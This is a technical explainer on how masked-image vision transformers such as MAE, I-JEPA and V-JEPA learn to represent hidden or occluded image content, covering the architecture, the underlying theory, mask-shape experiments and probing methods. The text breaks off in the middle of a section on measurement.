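# How masked-image encoders restore information about occluded objects across network layers

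## Masked-image encoders and what it means to restore a hidden object

A masked-image encoder is a neural network that learns to represent pictures without human labels. It is trained to predict a hidden part of each picture from the rest. After training, engineers usually discard the components that made the predictions and keep the encoder, which turns a picture into a grid of vectors. Other programs use those vectors to classify images, outline objects or estimate depth.

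The training task resembles a familiar problem in vision. People see a dog behind a fence as one whole dog, although the fence covers much of it. A network trained to predict missing image content might do something comparable. If it does, information about the covered part of the dog should first appear at some layer, and some component should put it there. The comparison is inexact, because training removes parts of the picture, whereas a fence replaces them with other visible content. "Restoring" the dog can also mean at least three different things.

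### How a vision transformer works

Most of these encoders are vision transformers. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, an architecture from language processing, to images with as few changes as they could. Their network cuts the picture into non-overlapping square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and one learned matrix, the same for every patch, maps them to a vector called the patch's token. Each token has 768 numbers in ViT-Base (12 layers), 1,024 in ViT-Large (24 layers) and 1,280 in ViT-Huge (32 layers).

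A patch's colour values don't show where in the picture it was, so the network adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector that differs for each place in the grid. Before training, these vectors contain no information about rows, columns or neighbours, so the network has to learn the picture's two-dimensional layout from data. An extra token that belongs to no patch, called the class token, summarises the whole picture.

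The tokens then pass through the layers. If x stands for the tokens as they enter a layer, the layer makes two updates:

x' = x + Attention(norm(x))

x'' = x' + MLP(norm(x'))

The function norm rescales each token on its own. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately, with the same weights at every position. The attention block mixes tokens. It consists of several heads, and what one head adds to token i is

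W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

where x_j is token j after the rescaling, W_V and W_O are learned matrices, and the weights A_ij are positive numbers that sum to one over j. The head computes these weights afresh for every picture, by comparing a vector derived from token i with a vector derived from each token j.

Attention and MLP blocks both add their outputs to a token rather than overwriting it. After twelve layers, a token equals its starting vector plus twelve attention outputs and twelve MLP outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The paper mainly studies small language models without MLP blocks, but the algebra is the same for images. It observes that whatever a block writes into the stream stays there until a later block writes something that cancels it, which matters a good deal for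 covered objects.

### Why hidden content has to come through attention

Shrink the picture to two patches. Token a represents a visible patch of fur. Token b stands for a hidden patch and starts out as a placeholder plus a position embedding. Now delete the attention blocks and keep as many MLP blocks as you like. After one layer b has become

b' = b + MLP(norm(b))

and after the next, b'' = b' + MLP(norm(b')). Token a appears nowhere on the right-hand side, and further layers will not bring it in. Paint the fur white instead of brown, and b comes out the same to the last decimal.

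A single attention head can carry information about the fur from token a to token b. In a simplified example without normalization, one coordinate records the fur's colour. It is +1 in token a if the fur is brown and −1 if it is white, and it starts at 0 in token b. A head that gives both tokens a weight of 0.5 and copies the coordinate unchanged adds 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 to token b when the fur is brown, and −0.5 when it is white. Later MLP blocks at b can amplify this faint signal, or combine it with the position embedding into something closer to "brown flank, lower left".

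Attention is the only operation in a plain vision transformer that moves information between positions. The patch matrix, position embeddings and normalization each act on one token at a time. Dosovitskiy and colleagues likewise describe the MLP layers as local and the attention layers as global. So anything the model infers about a hidden region from the visible parts of the image has to pass through attention at some layer.

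The argument is sound, but it concerns only the transport of information between tokens. An MLP block can still write a default that depends on position alone, such as blue near the top edge, because the weights store the statistics of the training set. The step from "ear here" to "torso below and to the right" could happen in an MLP block at the visible token before anything moves, in an MLP block at the hidden position afterwards, or in the attention weights, which determine which patches contribute. Only experiments on trained networks can distinguish these possibilities.

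### How training hides and predicts

The masked autoencoder, or MAE, is the easiest method to follow with numbers. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, train it like this:

1. Pick 147 of the 196 patches at random (75 per cent) and delete them. 49 remain.
2. Turn the 49 into tokens, add position embeddings and run them through the encoder. Out come 49 vectors.
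3. Append 147 copies of one learned vector, the mask token. Put all 196 vectors back into grid order and add position embeddings again, since otherwise the 147 copies would carry no information about their location.
4. Run the full set through the decoder, a smaller transformer with 8 layers by default.
5. Map each output to 768 pixel values and compute the mean squared error on the 147 hidden patches only.

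The mask fraction is high because neighbouring patches are so similar that, with only a few missing, a network could fill them in by extending lines and textures. Deleting patches also reduces computation, because attention compares every token with every other, and 49 tokens make a sixteenth as many pairs as 196. He et al. note that the decoder needs at least one block to carry information from visible tokens to mask tokens.

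*BEiT* (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2021), which came a few months earlier, sends all 196 patch positions through the encoder, including the masked ones. It replaces about 40 per cent of the patches with a learned mask vector, in contiguous blocks of at least 16 patches. A separate, previously trained network converts the picture into a grid of discrete codes from a vocabulary of 8,192, and a classifier predicts the code at each masked position. Bao and colleagues chose codes over pixels because, they argued, predicting pixels uses the network's capacity on short-range detail.

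*SimMIM* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cast doubt on that reason. It also feeds mask tokens into the encoder, but it hides squares of 32 by 32 pixels, covering 60 per cent of the picture by default, and predicts raw colour values through a single linear layer, with mean absolute error as the loss. This worked no worse than predicting codes. In MAE, too, pixels and codes performed almost equally well after fine-tuning (further training with labels), with 85.4 per cent accuracy on the ImageNet classification benchmark for normalised pixels and 85.3 for codes. SimMIM needs only one linear layer after the encoder because the encoder has already filled in the hidden content. As the survey *Masked Modeling for Self-supervised Representation Learning on Vision and Beyond* (2024) explains, mask tokens exchange information with the visible patches inside SimMIM's encoder, whereas MAE needs a transformer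 decoder for the same exchange.

I-JEPA goes back to deleting patches but changes the prediction target to feature vectors. In *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), training picks four target blocks, each covering 15 to 20 per cent of the picture, and one large context block, then removes any overlap with the targets from the context block. The context encoder processes only the remaining patches. A small transformer, the predictor, receives the encoder's output and one mask token for each patch of a target block, and outputs a feature vector for each of those patches. The target vectors come from a second encoder, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's. This difference between the encoders keeps the system from collapsing to the same vector for every picture.

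The second encoder processes the complete image, and the mask is applied only to its output. Because attention mixes information across patches, the target vector for a hidden patch may contain a good deal about the patch's surroundings, including parts that the context encoder also received. A low prediction error is therefore weaker evidence that the model inferred the hidden content than a low pixel error would be.

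V-JEPA applies the method to video. In *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024) divide 16-frame clips into patches of 16 by 16 pixels that span two frames each. A clip at 224 by 224 pixels yields 1,568 tokens, and the mask removes about 90 per cent of them. The mask covers the same area in every frame, which limits how much the network can copy from earlier or later frames. The paper also compares two ViT-Large models trained with the same data and masks. With their encoders frozen, the model that predicted features scored 73.7 per cent on the action-recognition benchmark Kinetics-400, and the one that predicted pixels scored 68.6.

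| Method | Share hidden | Predicted for hidden patches | Mask tokens enter at |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 75% | pixels | decoder |
| BEiT | about 40% | codes (one of 8,192) | encoder |
| SimMIM | 60% | pixels | encoder |
| I-JEPA | four blocks of 15–20% each | features | predictor |
| V-JEPA | about 90% | features | predictor |

The image methods date from 2021 to 2023, and the models now in use are larger descendants. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 6.7 billion parameters in 40 layers. The model combines an image-level loss with a patch-level loss from iBOT, a 2021 method. Its predecessor, DINOv2, computes the patch-level loss by giving a student network an image with masked patches and a teacher network the unmasked image, then comparing their outputs patch by patch (*DecoDINO*, 2025). The student's encoder holds mask tokens at the hidden positions, so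 filling-in takes place inside the encoder, as in BEiT and SimMIM, although DINOv3's targets are learned features.

In training at this scale, classification kept improving after roughly 200,000 steps while segmentation got worse, and the patch tokens grew steadily more similar to the class token. This matters for any layer-by-layer reading, because the patch tokens were coming to describe the whole image rather than their own locations. Siméoni and colleagues counter this with Gram anchoring. They compute the similarities between all pairs of patches in an image and penalise the squared difference between these and the similarities produced by an earlier, more local version of the model. The patch vectors can change as long as the pattern of similarities holds. How well this preserves what was in each patch is still under study. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*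 (2026), a variant that takes its first anchor from a model trained without the iBOT loss made local appearance easier to decode from deep layers, more consistently in ViT-Large than in ViT-Base.

For video, *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) kept the V-JEPA objective and scaled it to more than a million hours of video and an encoder of a billion parameters. V-JEPA 2.1, released in March 2026, has up to two billion parameters and makes one change to the loss, which reveals something about the visible tokens.

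### Masking and occlusion

During training, the encoders in MAE, I-JEPA and V-JEPA have no tokens for hidden patches. MAE's encoder, for example, takes in 49 vectors and outputs 49, all for visible patches. The encoder can therefore only add information to the visible tokens, so the token for a patch showing an ear might also come to carry information about the body below. The decoder or predictor fills in the hidden region later.

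*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that visible tokens carry information from beyond their own patch. Its predecessor, V-JEPA 2, computes its loss on masked positions only. The researchers suspected that, because this loss does not require visible tokens to encode their own patch, those tokens can encode information about the whole scene instead. They added a loss on the visible tokens and tested segmentation on the ADE20K benchmark using a linear layer on the frozen features. The average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 22.2 to 33.8 per cent. Action recognition on another benchmark fell from 72.8 to 62.5 per cent, then recovered to 72.1 per cent when they also applied the losses to intermediate layers. The trade-off between the two tasks fits their explanation well, but it does not show what the visible tokens had been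 carrying, which could as easily be the general type of scene as the covered half of an object.

If a fence is painted over part of a dog in an unmasked image, the trained encoder now has tokens for all 196 positions, including the covered ones. It can represent the missing parts of the dog in the covered tokens, using information that attention carries from the visible parts. In other respects, restoring the dog is harder than under masking. The covered tokens initially describe wood, and that description stays in the residual stream unless some block cancels it. No mask token marks them as unreliable, so the network would have to infer from the image that the wood is in front of something else.

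Training does not require the encoder to restore an object hidden behind another. Suppose a training photograph contains a dog behind a fence, and the mask falls on a slat. MAE has to predict the slat's pixels, because the camera recorded the slat, and a prediction of fur counts as an error. The feature targets of I-JEPA and V-JEPA are also computed from the photograph with the slat in it. If these encoders represent the covered part of the dog, they do so as a by-product of training.

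The number of tokens also changes, from 49 per image when an MAE encoder is trained to 196 when it is used. BEiT and SimMIM have the opposite mismatch, because they train with mask tokens in the input and later run on images without them. He and colleagues tested the effect of this mismatch by putting mask tokens into the MAE encoder. The accuracy of a linear classifier on frozen features dropped from 73.5 to 59.6 per cent, which they attribute to the gap between training and use.

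Given the fence's outline, an experimenter can turn occlusion back into masking by deleting every patch the fence touches. But patches are 16 pixels wide and the fence doesn't line up with the patch grid, so some patches contain both slat and fur. Deleting those patches also removes evidence about the dog.

### Three meanings of "restoring"

Occlusion invariance, the weakest of the three, means that the network's representation of a partly hidden picture stays close to its representation of the full one. *Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature* (2022) measures it with CKA (centred kernel alignment), a score of how similar two sets of representations are. One set comes from full pictures and the other from the same pictures with a growing share of patches dropped, so the test uses masking rather than actual occlusion. An MAE model trained on a single image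 for five epochs (passes through the data) already showed this invariance, but lost it after fine-tuning. A single image can teach a network very little about what objects look like, so the invariance in that model cannot depend on much knowledge of objects.

Completion means producing pixels or feature vectors for the hidden positions. The training losses measure this, but a model can score well without recovering the true content. The MAE reconstructions that He and colleagues show often differ from the original picture but are still plausible. This is expected when the visible patches leave several possibilities open, because a squared-error loss favours the average of the possibilities and an absolute-error loss favours the median. Better completion also does not reliably make a better encoder. When Xie and colleagues replaced their linear layer with much heavier prediction heads, which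 can generate better images, accuracy after fine-tuning fell slightly, from 82.8 to 82.5 per cent with the largest head.

When people speak of perceiving the whole dog, they usually mean recovering object structure. The activations would have to contain the covered object's identity, its extent (which covered positions belong to it) and its boundary. They would also have to indicate that the fragments on either side of the fence are parts of one object.

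A photograph might show a spotted dog behind a fence of broad vertical slats, with its head visible in one gap, part of its flank in the next and its tail in a third. An encoder might achieve invariance alone by recognising the head and producing nearly the same summary as for the dog in the open, while the tokens under the slats encode only wood. If the slat patches are deleted, a decoder might fill the holes with convincing spotted fur by continuing the texture from both sides. It would do the same for two dogs standing nose to tail, so it would complete the surface without determining how many animals there are. The decoder might instead fill the holes with slats, which would complete the photograph plausibly but restore none of the dog.

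An encoder can also restore structure without restoring the pixels or the summary. The tokens under the slats might encode that they belong to the same animal as the flank to the left, and where its back runs, while the decoder produces a grey blur because nothing visible determines where the hidden spots are. The summary may also have changed, because a dog behind a fence is a different picture from a dog on a lawn, and a useful summary should reflect that.

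Each meaning of "restore" requires a different measurement. Comparing two summaries measures invariance, and scoring the outputs at hidden positions measures completion. Measuring structure requires examining the covered tokens, either with a linear probe, which tests what information a simple classifier can decode from them, or with activation patching, which tests whether the rest of the network uses that information.

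## Theory of what visible patches can reveal, and training runs that test it

A network can restore a hidden region only as far as the visible patches carry information about it, which depends on the statistics of images and on the mask. The loss function determines how much of that information the encoder has to keep. Several mathematical accounts and two recent sets of training runs examine what training rewards, but not which layers restore the information. None of the experiments places one object in front of another.

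### How much one patch determines another

Suppose a picture consists of two patches of one pixel each, with brightness x₁ and x₂. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, they follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and their correlation is r. The mask hides x₂. If a network guesses w·x₁, its mean squared error is

E(x₂ − w·x₁)² = 1 − 2wr + w²

This error is smallest at w = r, where it equals 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.9, the best guess is 0.9 times the visible brightness, and the error is 0.19. With a correlation of 0.5, the error is 0.75. With no correlation, the network can only guess the average, and the error is 1. No nonlinear network can do better, because the distribution is Gaussian. Given x₁, the hidden pixel varies around r·x₁ with variance 1 − r², and nothing visible helps predict that variation.

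Patches of photographs are not Gaussian, and a deep network can use relations that a correlation misses, but the same division holds. The best guess is the average of the possible contents, and the spread around it remains as error. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) points out that this average is useful only if the possible contents cluster around one point. If a hidden patch is black or white with equal probability, the best guess is a grey that never occurs. The paper argues that images often meet this condition, because textures, object boundaries and neighbouring patches constrain what is missing. That seems right when one patch in the middle of a dog's flank is hidden, but much less so when the whole flank is.

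The two-pixel calculation has an exact counterpart for larger pictures. Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, solved a masked autoencoder in which the encoder is a single matrix A and the decoder a single matrix B. The mask sets each patch to zero with probability m, and the loss covers visible patches as well as hidden ones. Averaged over all masks, the loss becomes

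‖X − (1−m)XAB‖² + m(1−m)‖GAB‖²

where X holds the training pictures and G depends only on correlations inside patches. The first term resembles the loss of an ordinary autoencoder, which compresses a complete picture and rebuilds it. The second makes it costly to rebuild a pixel from its own patch. If pixels in different patches were uncorrelated, masking would change nothing, and the best A and B would be those of the ordinary autoencoder.

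Applied to the two-pixel picture without compression, this solution gives the neighbouring pixel a weight of

m·r / (1 − (1−m)²r²)

For r = 0.8 the weight is 0 without masking, 0.17 when m is 0.1 and 0.625 when m is 0.75. It approaches 0.8, the value of r, as m approaches 1. The weight stays below r because one fixed pair of matrices has to serve two situations. When a pixel is visible, copying it is best and the neighbour only adds error. When it is hidden, the neighbour deserves the full weight r, and more masking makes this case more common. (A real MAE doesn't have to compromise like this, since mask tokens tell its decoder which positions are missing.)

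Bisulco and colleagues also examined which pixels the linear encoder weights most heavily. They used rings of 32 binary pixels in which neighbours tend to have the same value, cut them into patches of 8 and compressed them to 6 numbers. The ordinary autoencoder learned smooth waves across the whole ring. The masked one gave most weight to pixels at the edges of patches, which correlate most strongly with the neighbouring patch. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the linear MAE used more distant pixels than the ordinary autoencoder did, and the distance increased with both patch size and mask fraction.

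A linear model captures only pairwise correlations and has no attention, so the researchers repeated the measurement on trained transformers. They computed the Jacobian, the table of how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes slightly. Larger patches again widened the reach, but the mask fraction had a much weaker effect than before. The pattern also varied between images. In a photograph of a horse, the reconstruction of one pixel depended on a person's shirt, while a background pixel depended on similar background elsewhere. Unlike the matrices, the deep network can therefore select its sources by content. However, the Jacobian relates only input pixels to output pixels, so it combines the effects of all the layers in between.

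### Interpolation over the whole image

Attention is the obvious candidate for choosing sources by content. Cao, Xu and Clifton (2022), in *How to Understand Masked Autoencoders*, describe it as an integral over the picture. If the patches are small enough, the weighted sum that a head computes for one patch approximates

z(x) = (1/α(x)) ∫ κ(x, x′) v(x′) dx′

Here x and x′ are positions, v(x′) is the vector that the patch at x′ supplies, κ measures how strongly the two positions interact, and α scales the weights so that they add up to one. Non-local means, an older method for removing noise from photographs, has the same form. It replaces each pixel with an average of similar pixels from anywhere in the picture. Its formula for κ is fixed, whereas a transformer learns one.

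Cao and colleagues then apply this to the first layer of MAE's decoder, where every hidden position holds the same mask token. They prove that a suitable change to the attention weights can replace the mask token with zero, with an error that shrinks as the number of patches grows. Each hidden position then receives a weighted sum of the vectors at visible positions across the whole image, not just the nearest patches, which they call global interpolation.

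"Globally" is a weaker claim than it sounds. Attention weights are always positive, so a hidden patch formally draws on the entire image even if 99 per cent of the weight falls on its neighbour. The proof does not bound the share that distant patches contribute. To extend the result to later layers, Cao and colleagues rely on a theorem that attention changes the vectors only a little from one layer to the next. The theorem assumes that heads pass vectors on unchanged and that the weights depend only on the offset between two positions. Trained heads meet neither condition, and in the horse example the sources shift with content.

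A weighted sum of vectors for fur and grass only blends the two, so the outline of an animal's back between them has to come from somewhere else. Cao and colleagues attribute it to the MLP blocks, which can compute new functions of content and position, but they support this with a heuristic argument rather than a proof. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2024) study how the weights are learned. They prove what a one-layer transformer learns from masked reconstruction on data where features correlate with positions, and use the result to explain why trained models develop local and varied attention patterns. Because the theory covers only one layer, it can't explain how work is divided between layers.

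### Which hidden cause the patches share

A theory about objects needs a model of how pictures are generated, because correlations and kernels don't refer to objects. In *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023) assume that unobserved variables at several levels generate a picture. High-level variables generate lower-level ones, with some independent noise at each step, and the lowest generate the pixels. Pixels never influence each other directly. They also assume that every step is invertible, so each variable determines its immediate causes and the noise.

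Under these assumptions, Kong and colleagues prove that for each mask there is a unique smallest set of variables, c, that contains everything the visible part reveals about the hidden part. They also prove that an MAE at its optimum recovers c, up to a one-to-one recoding. The proof requires the encoder to be part of an invertible function and the number of dimensions in c to be known.

The mask therefore determines which level of variables the encoder has to infer. For example, a variable for "spotted dog facing left" might generate variables for head, flank and tail, which in turn generate pixels. If the mask hides one patch of the flank, the flank variable links that patch to its visible neighbours, and the encoder only needs to represent fur. If the mask hides the entire flank, the link to the head and tail runs through the dog variable, so the encoder has to infer that variable. If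 the mask hides everything except one patch of flank, that patch mostly provides information about the fur around it, and the encoder again only needs to represent fur. High-level variables should therefore emerge at intermediate mask fractions.

To test this, Kong and colleagues trained ViT-Base models with different mask fractions and fitted linear classifiers to the frozen features. ImageNet accuracy was 47.5 per cent at a mask fraction of 10 per cent, 60.1 at 50, 67.4 at 75 and 63.0 at 90. A measure of how far the models classify by shape rather than texture was 0.135 at 10 per cent, about 0.25 at the three middle settings and 0.20 at 90. Both measures rise and then fall, which fits the theory. Kong and colleagues also describe the features from 90 per cent masking as similar to those from 10 per cent, but on both measures those features are closer to the ones from 75 per cent.

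The patch-size results also don't fit the theory neatly. With three quarters of the image hidden, accuracy rose from 62.6 per cent with 8-pixel masked squares to 69.0 per cent with 16-pixel squares and 73.3 per cent with 32-pixel squares. The paper's text describes a sharp drop at 32 pixels, but its table shows a rise, so these figures don't show a size beyond which accuracy falls.

The theorem has two gaps that matter for hidden objects. It would still hold if a one-to-one recoding scrambled a variable so much that no linear probe could find it. It also covers only the causes of the recorded pixels, so when a mask covers a fence slat with a dog behind it, the guarantee applies to the fence but not to the dog.

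### Agreement between partial views

*Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature*, which measured how little MAE's features change when patches disappear, also offers a reason for this stability. MAE's loss is

‖D(E(visible)) − hidden pixels‖²

with encoder E and decoder D. If the encoder loses almost nothing, another decoder D′ could reproduce the hidden pixels from E(hidden), the encoding of the hidden patches alone. Substituting that in gives

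‖D(E(visible)) − D′(E(hidden))‖²

After this substitution, the loss compares two partial views of one picture, much as contrastive learning does. Contrastive methods train a network to give similar vectors to two altered versions of a picture and dissimilar vectors to different pictures. Training on this loss pushes the encoder towards features from which the same content can be decoded, whichever patches it receives. The substitution depends on the encoder being nearly lossless, and even then only the decoded results have to agree. The two encodings may still differ in ways that don't affect the decoders' output, so invariance to the choice of patches is plausible but not proven.

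The paper tests the idea by replacing the pixel loss with a contrastive one. After 100 epochs of training and fine-tuning, the contrastive version reached 82.9 per cent accuracy, against 83.1 for MAE, so using pixels as the target seems to matter little if the network is fine-tuned. Training on a single picture gave 82.3 per cent after fine-tuning, compared with 80.9 for a network that started from random weights. With 1,000 pictures, accuracy after fine-tuning was 82.2 per cent, but a linear classifier on the frozen features reached only 13.8. Masked training evidently gives the network useful starting weights long before its features contain much information about objects.

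Huang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Mask Invariant Mutual Information for Masked Image Modeling*, object that such accounts rely on adding a second view that MAE never computes. They argue instead from information theory that an encoder should keep the information that visible and hidden patches share and discard the rest. In the two-pixel picture, the shared information is −½·log₂(1 − r²), where r is the correlation, or about 1.2 bits at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.2 bits at 0.5. They added one loss that rewards agreement between differently masked copies of a picture and another that penalises leftover detail about the input. After 400 epochs this model reached 83.9 per cent on ImageNet, half a point above an MAE trained for 1,600. The gain suggests that plain MAE does not balance these two goals very well by itself.

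### Masks as measurements

Mask fraction is an incomplete description of a mask, because two masks can hide equally many patches and leave very different problems. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, treat the mask as a linear measurement. Write the picture as a vector x, and let P be the operation that keeps only the visible pixels. If a pattern ψ is zero everywhere outside the hidden region, then

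P(x + cψ) = P(x)

for every number c. Patterns like this form the null space of the measurement. The visible pixels do not constrain how much of ψ the picture contains, so any value for c has to come from prior knowledge about pictures.

Masks that hide the same number of pixels have null spaces of the same size, but they differ in how much of a typical photograph lies in that space. Xie and Alanwar break pictures down into Haar wavelets, simple light-and-dark patterns on squares of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128 pixels. A 64-pixel pattern vanishes completely only if its whole 64-by-64 square is hidden. In 512 photographs, patterns of 32, 64 and 128 pixels carried about 70 per cent of the energy (the squared variation around the average). A large masked block erases many of these coarse patterns, while a horizontal strip one patch high erases hardly any, however long it is, because part of each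 pattern's square stays visible.

From this they derive a score, ν, which can be computed from a mask before training. It measures what fraction of the coarse squares touching the target patches contain no visible patch, with each scale weighted by how much energy photographs have at that scale.

An encoder can lower its training loss only by keeping information that helps prediction. If smooth interpolation from nearby pixels predicts the target almost as well as any method could, an encoder that supports interpolation is already close to the minimum loss. Representing the dog would then barely lower the loss, so training does little to make the encoder represent it.

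### What happened with eight mask shapes

Xie and Alanwar tested this in 151 training runs on images and video. For the main comparison, they trained I-JEPA with a small vision transformer on ImageNet-100, a subset of 126,689 pictures in 100 classes. Each picture had 92 target patches and 76 visible ones, and only the arrangement of the targets changed. They then fitted a linear classifier to the frozen features. In a second series, they kept the same masks and network but trained the network to predict pixels.

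| Shape of the hidden targets | ν | Accuracy, feature targets | Accuracy, pixel targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strips one patch high | 0.02 | 40.3% | 52.9% |
| Evenly dispersed patches | 0.02 | 42.0% | 53.1% |
| Random patches | 0.03 | 40.8% | 55.1% |
| Twelve blocks | 0.10 | 49.1% | 59.2% |
| Four blocks | 0.18 | 64.3% | 59.8% |
| Two blocks | 0.26 | 65.3% | 59.1% |
| Quadrants of the picture | 0.31 | 57.0% | 55.5% |
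| One block | 0.35 | 62.9% | 58.3% |

The most informative result is that strips scored 24 points lower than four blocks, close to random patches, even though the strips are contiguous and cover the same area as the blocks. An explanation based on area or contiguity would have predicted similar scores for strips and blocks. Three classical inpainting algorithms, which fill holes by assuming that pictures are smooth, had also restored strips about as easily as scattered patches, and blocks with much more difficulty.

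A finer experiment used four blocks throughout. For each picture, the researchers drew 16 placements and kept either the one with the highest ν or the one with the lowest. The high-ν runs scored better in all five pairs, by 6.5 points on average. Most of the difference came from the low-ν placements doing worse than an ordinary draw, so choosing masks with a higher ν than usual would bring little improvement.

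The block-trained features also contained less information about individual pixels. A linear model used to recover a patch's own colours from its token generally did worse on the encoders that classified best. If the choice of task had only made learning better or worse overall, both results would have moved in the same direction. Strips were an exception, since they lost pixel detail without improving classification, and Xie and Alanwar have no explanation for this.

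A fence slat 16 pixels wide is a strip in this sense, so simple interpolation from both sides can fill in much of the fur it covers. Success with narrow slats is therefore weak evidence that an encoder represents the dog. A wide panel would be a harder and more informative test.

Hiding more content does not always help, as the drop for quadrants suggests. Targets also need visible patches close enough to predict them from. On images, these two requirements are nearly impossible to separate, because masks that hide more coarse content almost always leave fewer targets next to a visible patch. They can be separated on video. With half of each clip hidden, the best features came from the masks that did most to prevent interpolation and copying from neighbouring frames. Hiding blocks through the whole clip gave 41.7 per cent on the action-recognition benchmark UCF101, against 38.1 for hiding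 scattered tokens. With 90 per cent hidden, scattered tokens did better, at 40.6 against 36.2 for blocks. Hiding whole frames gave the worst results at both fractions, because neighbouring frames reveal most of the missing content when half the clip is hidden, and too little visible content is nearby when 90 per cent is hidden.

The same trade-off appeared within V-JEPA's masks. Making 100 tokens visible inside the hidden blocks raised accuracy from 36.0 to 48.7 per cent, while hiding 100 more tokens outside the blocks lowered it to 33.7 per cent. All these results come from small models, mostly with two runs per setting. At this scale, V-JEPA's blocks did worse than random patches hidden throughout the clip, but its developers found the opposite with larger models. In another test, on sound spectrograms, ν did not predict which masks would work.

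### Why a fixed target changes the result

Changing the mask shape changed accuracy by 25 points with feature targets but by only 7 with pixel targets. Pixel targets stay the same however the encoder changes, but I-JEPA's feature targets change with the encoder, so training can make them easier to predict. If the encoder represents mostly smooth local appearance, its targets do too, so interpolation predicts them well and the loss is low. With strips or scattered patches, training can settle into this state. *Predictive Closure* (2026) makes the general point that the objective does not specify which features to keep, because the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target.

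Xie and Alanwar broke the loop by freezing a finished encoder from a four-block run and training new encoders to predict its features. Before training, they wrote down that a gap between random and block masks of at most 8 points would support their account, and a gap of 15 or more would count against it.

| Target encoder | Random patches | Four blocks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | 42.1% | 61.2% | 19.1 points |
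| Frozen | 67.3% | 68.8% | 1.5 points |

(The block result differs from the 64.3 per cent above because these runs used another type of graphics card, which shifted accuracy by a few points.)

The frozen features already carry much information about what is in the picture, so the new encoder has to pick up evidence about content to predict them, whichever patches are missing. It cannot simplify these targets, because they are frozen. The random-mask encoders had the easier task, with a final loss of 0.116 against 0.161, and still learned almost equally useful features, so difficulty doesn't explain the outcome either.

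With two runs per mask, the true gap could be as large as about 7 points. The frozen encoder was also trained with block masks. One trained with random-patch masks might supply low-level targets and restore part of the gap, but Xie and Alanwar did not test this. Mask shape can also matter when the targets are pixels. Xie and Alanwar note that MAE with 75 per cent masking lost 9.6 points in linear classification when blocks replaced random patches, so the small spread in their own runs may be specific to the amount they masked.

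### Whether a predictable factor gets encoded

A dog's visible head can make its covered flank predictable, but a trained encoder may still not represent the flank. In *Shared Is Not Enough*, Kakati (2026) tested whether predictability is enough, using simulated pictures in which every underlying factor is known. The pictures show showers of particles spreading through a block of lead. Each particle has a position, an energy and a shape, which describes how its energy spreads out. Kakati generated pairs of pictures with the same particles but different random noise, so each particle's shape was common to both. An I-JEPA encoder received part of one picture and had to predict features of hidden regions in the other.

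Kakati then used a probe to predict the shape from the frozen encoder. The probe's score is the reduction in error compared with always guessing the median, so 0 means it did no better than that guess. For comparison, Kakati trained the same encoder with SimCLR and BYOL, which match summaries of complete pictures.

| Training method | Median score for shape |
|---|---|
| I-JEPA, default predictor | 0.061 |
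| SimCLR | 0.153 |
| BYOL | 0.155 |
| I-JEPA, predictor twice as deep | 0.184 |
| I-JEPA, predictor twice as wide | 0.233 |

With the default predictor, which has half the encoder's width and depth, I-JEPA reached about 40 per cent of SimCLR's score. It scored about as low when all training particles had the same shape, so varying the shape that the two pictures shared had added almost nothing. When the predictor was as wide as the encoder, all six I-JEPA encoders scored above every SimCLR and BYOL encoder. The data, masks and encoder size had not changed, so what could be read from the encoder depended on the capacity of the predictor, which engineers discard after training.

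One possible explanation is that a small predictor favours features that are easy to predict over factors that show only faintly in the picture. The result for particle energy, which was also common to both pictures, fits this explanation. The default I-JEPA reached 81 per cent of SimCLR's score on energy. Kakati leaves the cause open. The encoders are also tiny, with only 0.7 million parameters.

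An encoder with random, untrained weights scored 0.310, higher than every trained encoder, and the probe scored 0.322 on the raw patches with no encoder at all. The information about shape was therefore already in the input, which limits the sense in which the trained encoders can be said to have "encoded" it. Training either removed some of this information or stored it in a form that the probe could not read, and Kakati's measurements are not enough to determine which.

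## Layer-by-layer observation: attention maps, similarity and linear probes

Kakati's trained encoders would have looked informative without the untrained encoder for comparison, and the same caution applies to much of what researchers have observed inside masked encoders. In these studies, researchers run pictures through a trained network and record the activations at each layer, without changing anything. They mostly measure how far attention reaches, how much a vector changes when part of the picture disappears, and what a simple classifier can read from that vector. Most of these tests use missing or blurred patches, and only a few involve anything like one object in front of another.

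### What each measurement computes

Mean attention distance is the average distance, in pixels, between a patch and the patches it draws on. For one head with attention weights A_ij it is

d = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j A_ij · |p_i − p_j|

where p_i is the centre of patch i and N is the number of patches. A head that only copies each token onto itself scores 0. A head that weights all 196 patches of a 224-pixel picture equally, whatever the picture contains, scores about 116. A high value therefore doesn't mean that the head has found relevant evidence far away. Very different heads can also share a score: one that splits its weight between its own patch and a patch 160 pixels away scores 80, and so does one that draws only on patches 80 pixels away. Many studies also report the entropy of the weights, which is low when a head concentrates on a few patches and high when it spreads widely.

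Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, here the embedding z of a clean picture and the embedding z′ of the same picture with something hidden:

cos(z, z′) = (z · z′) / (|z| |z′|)

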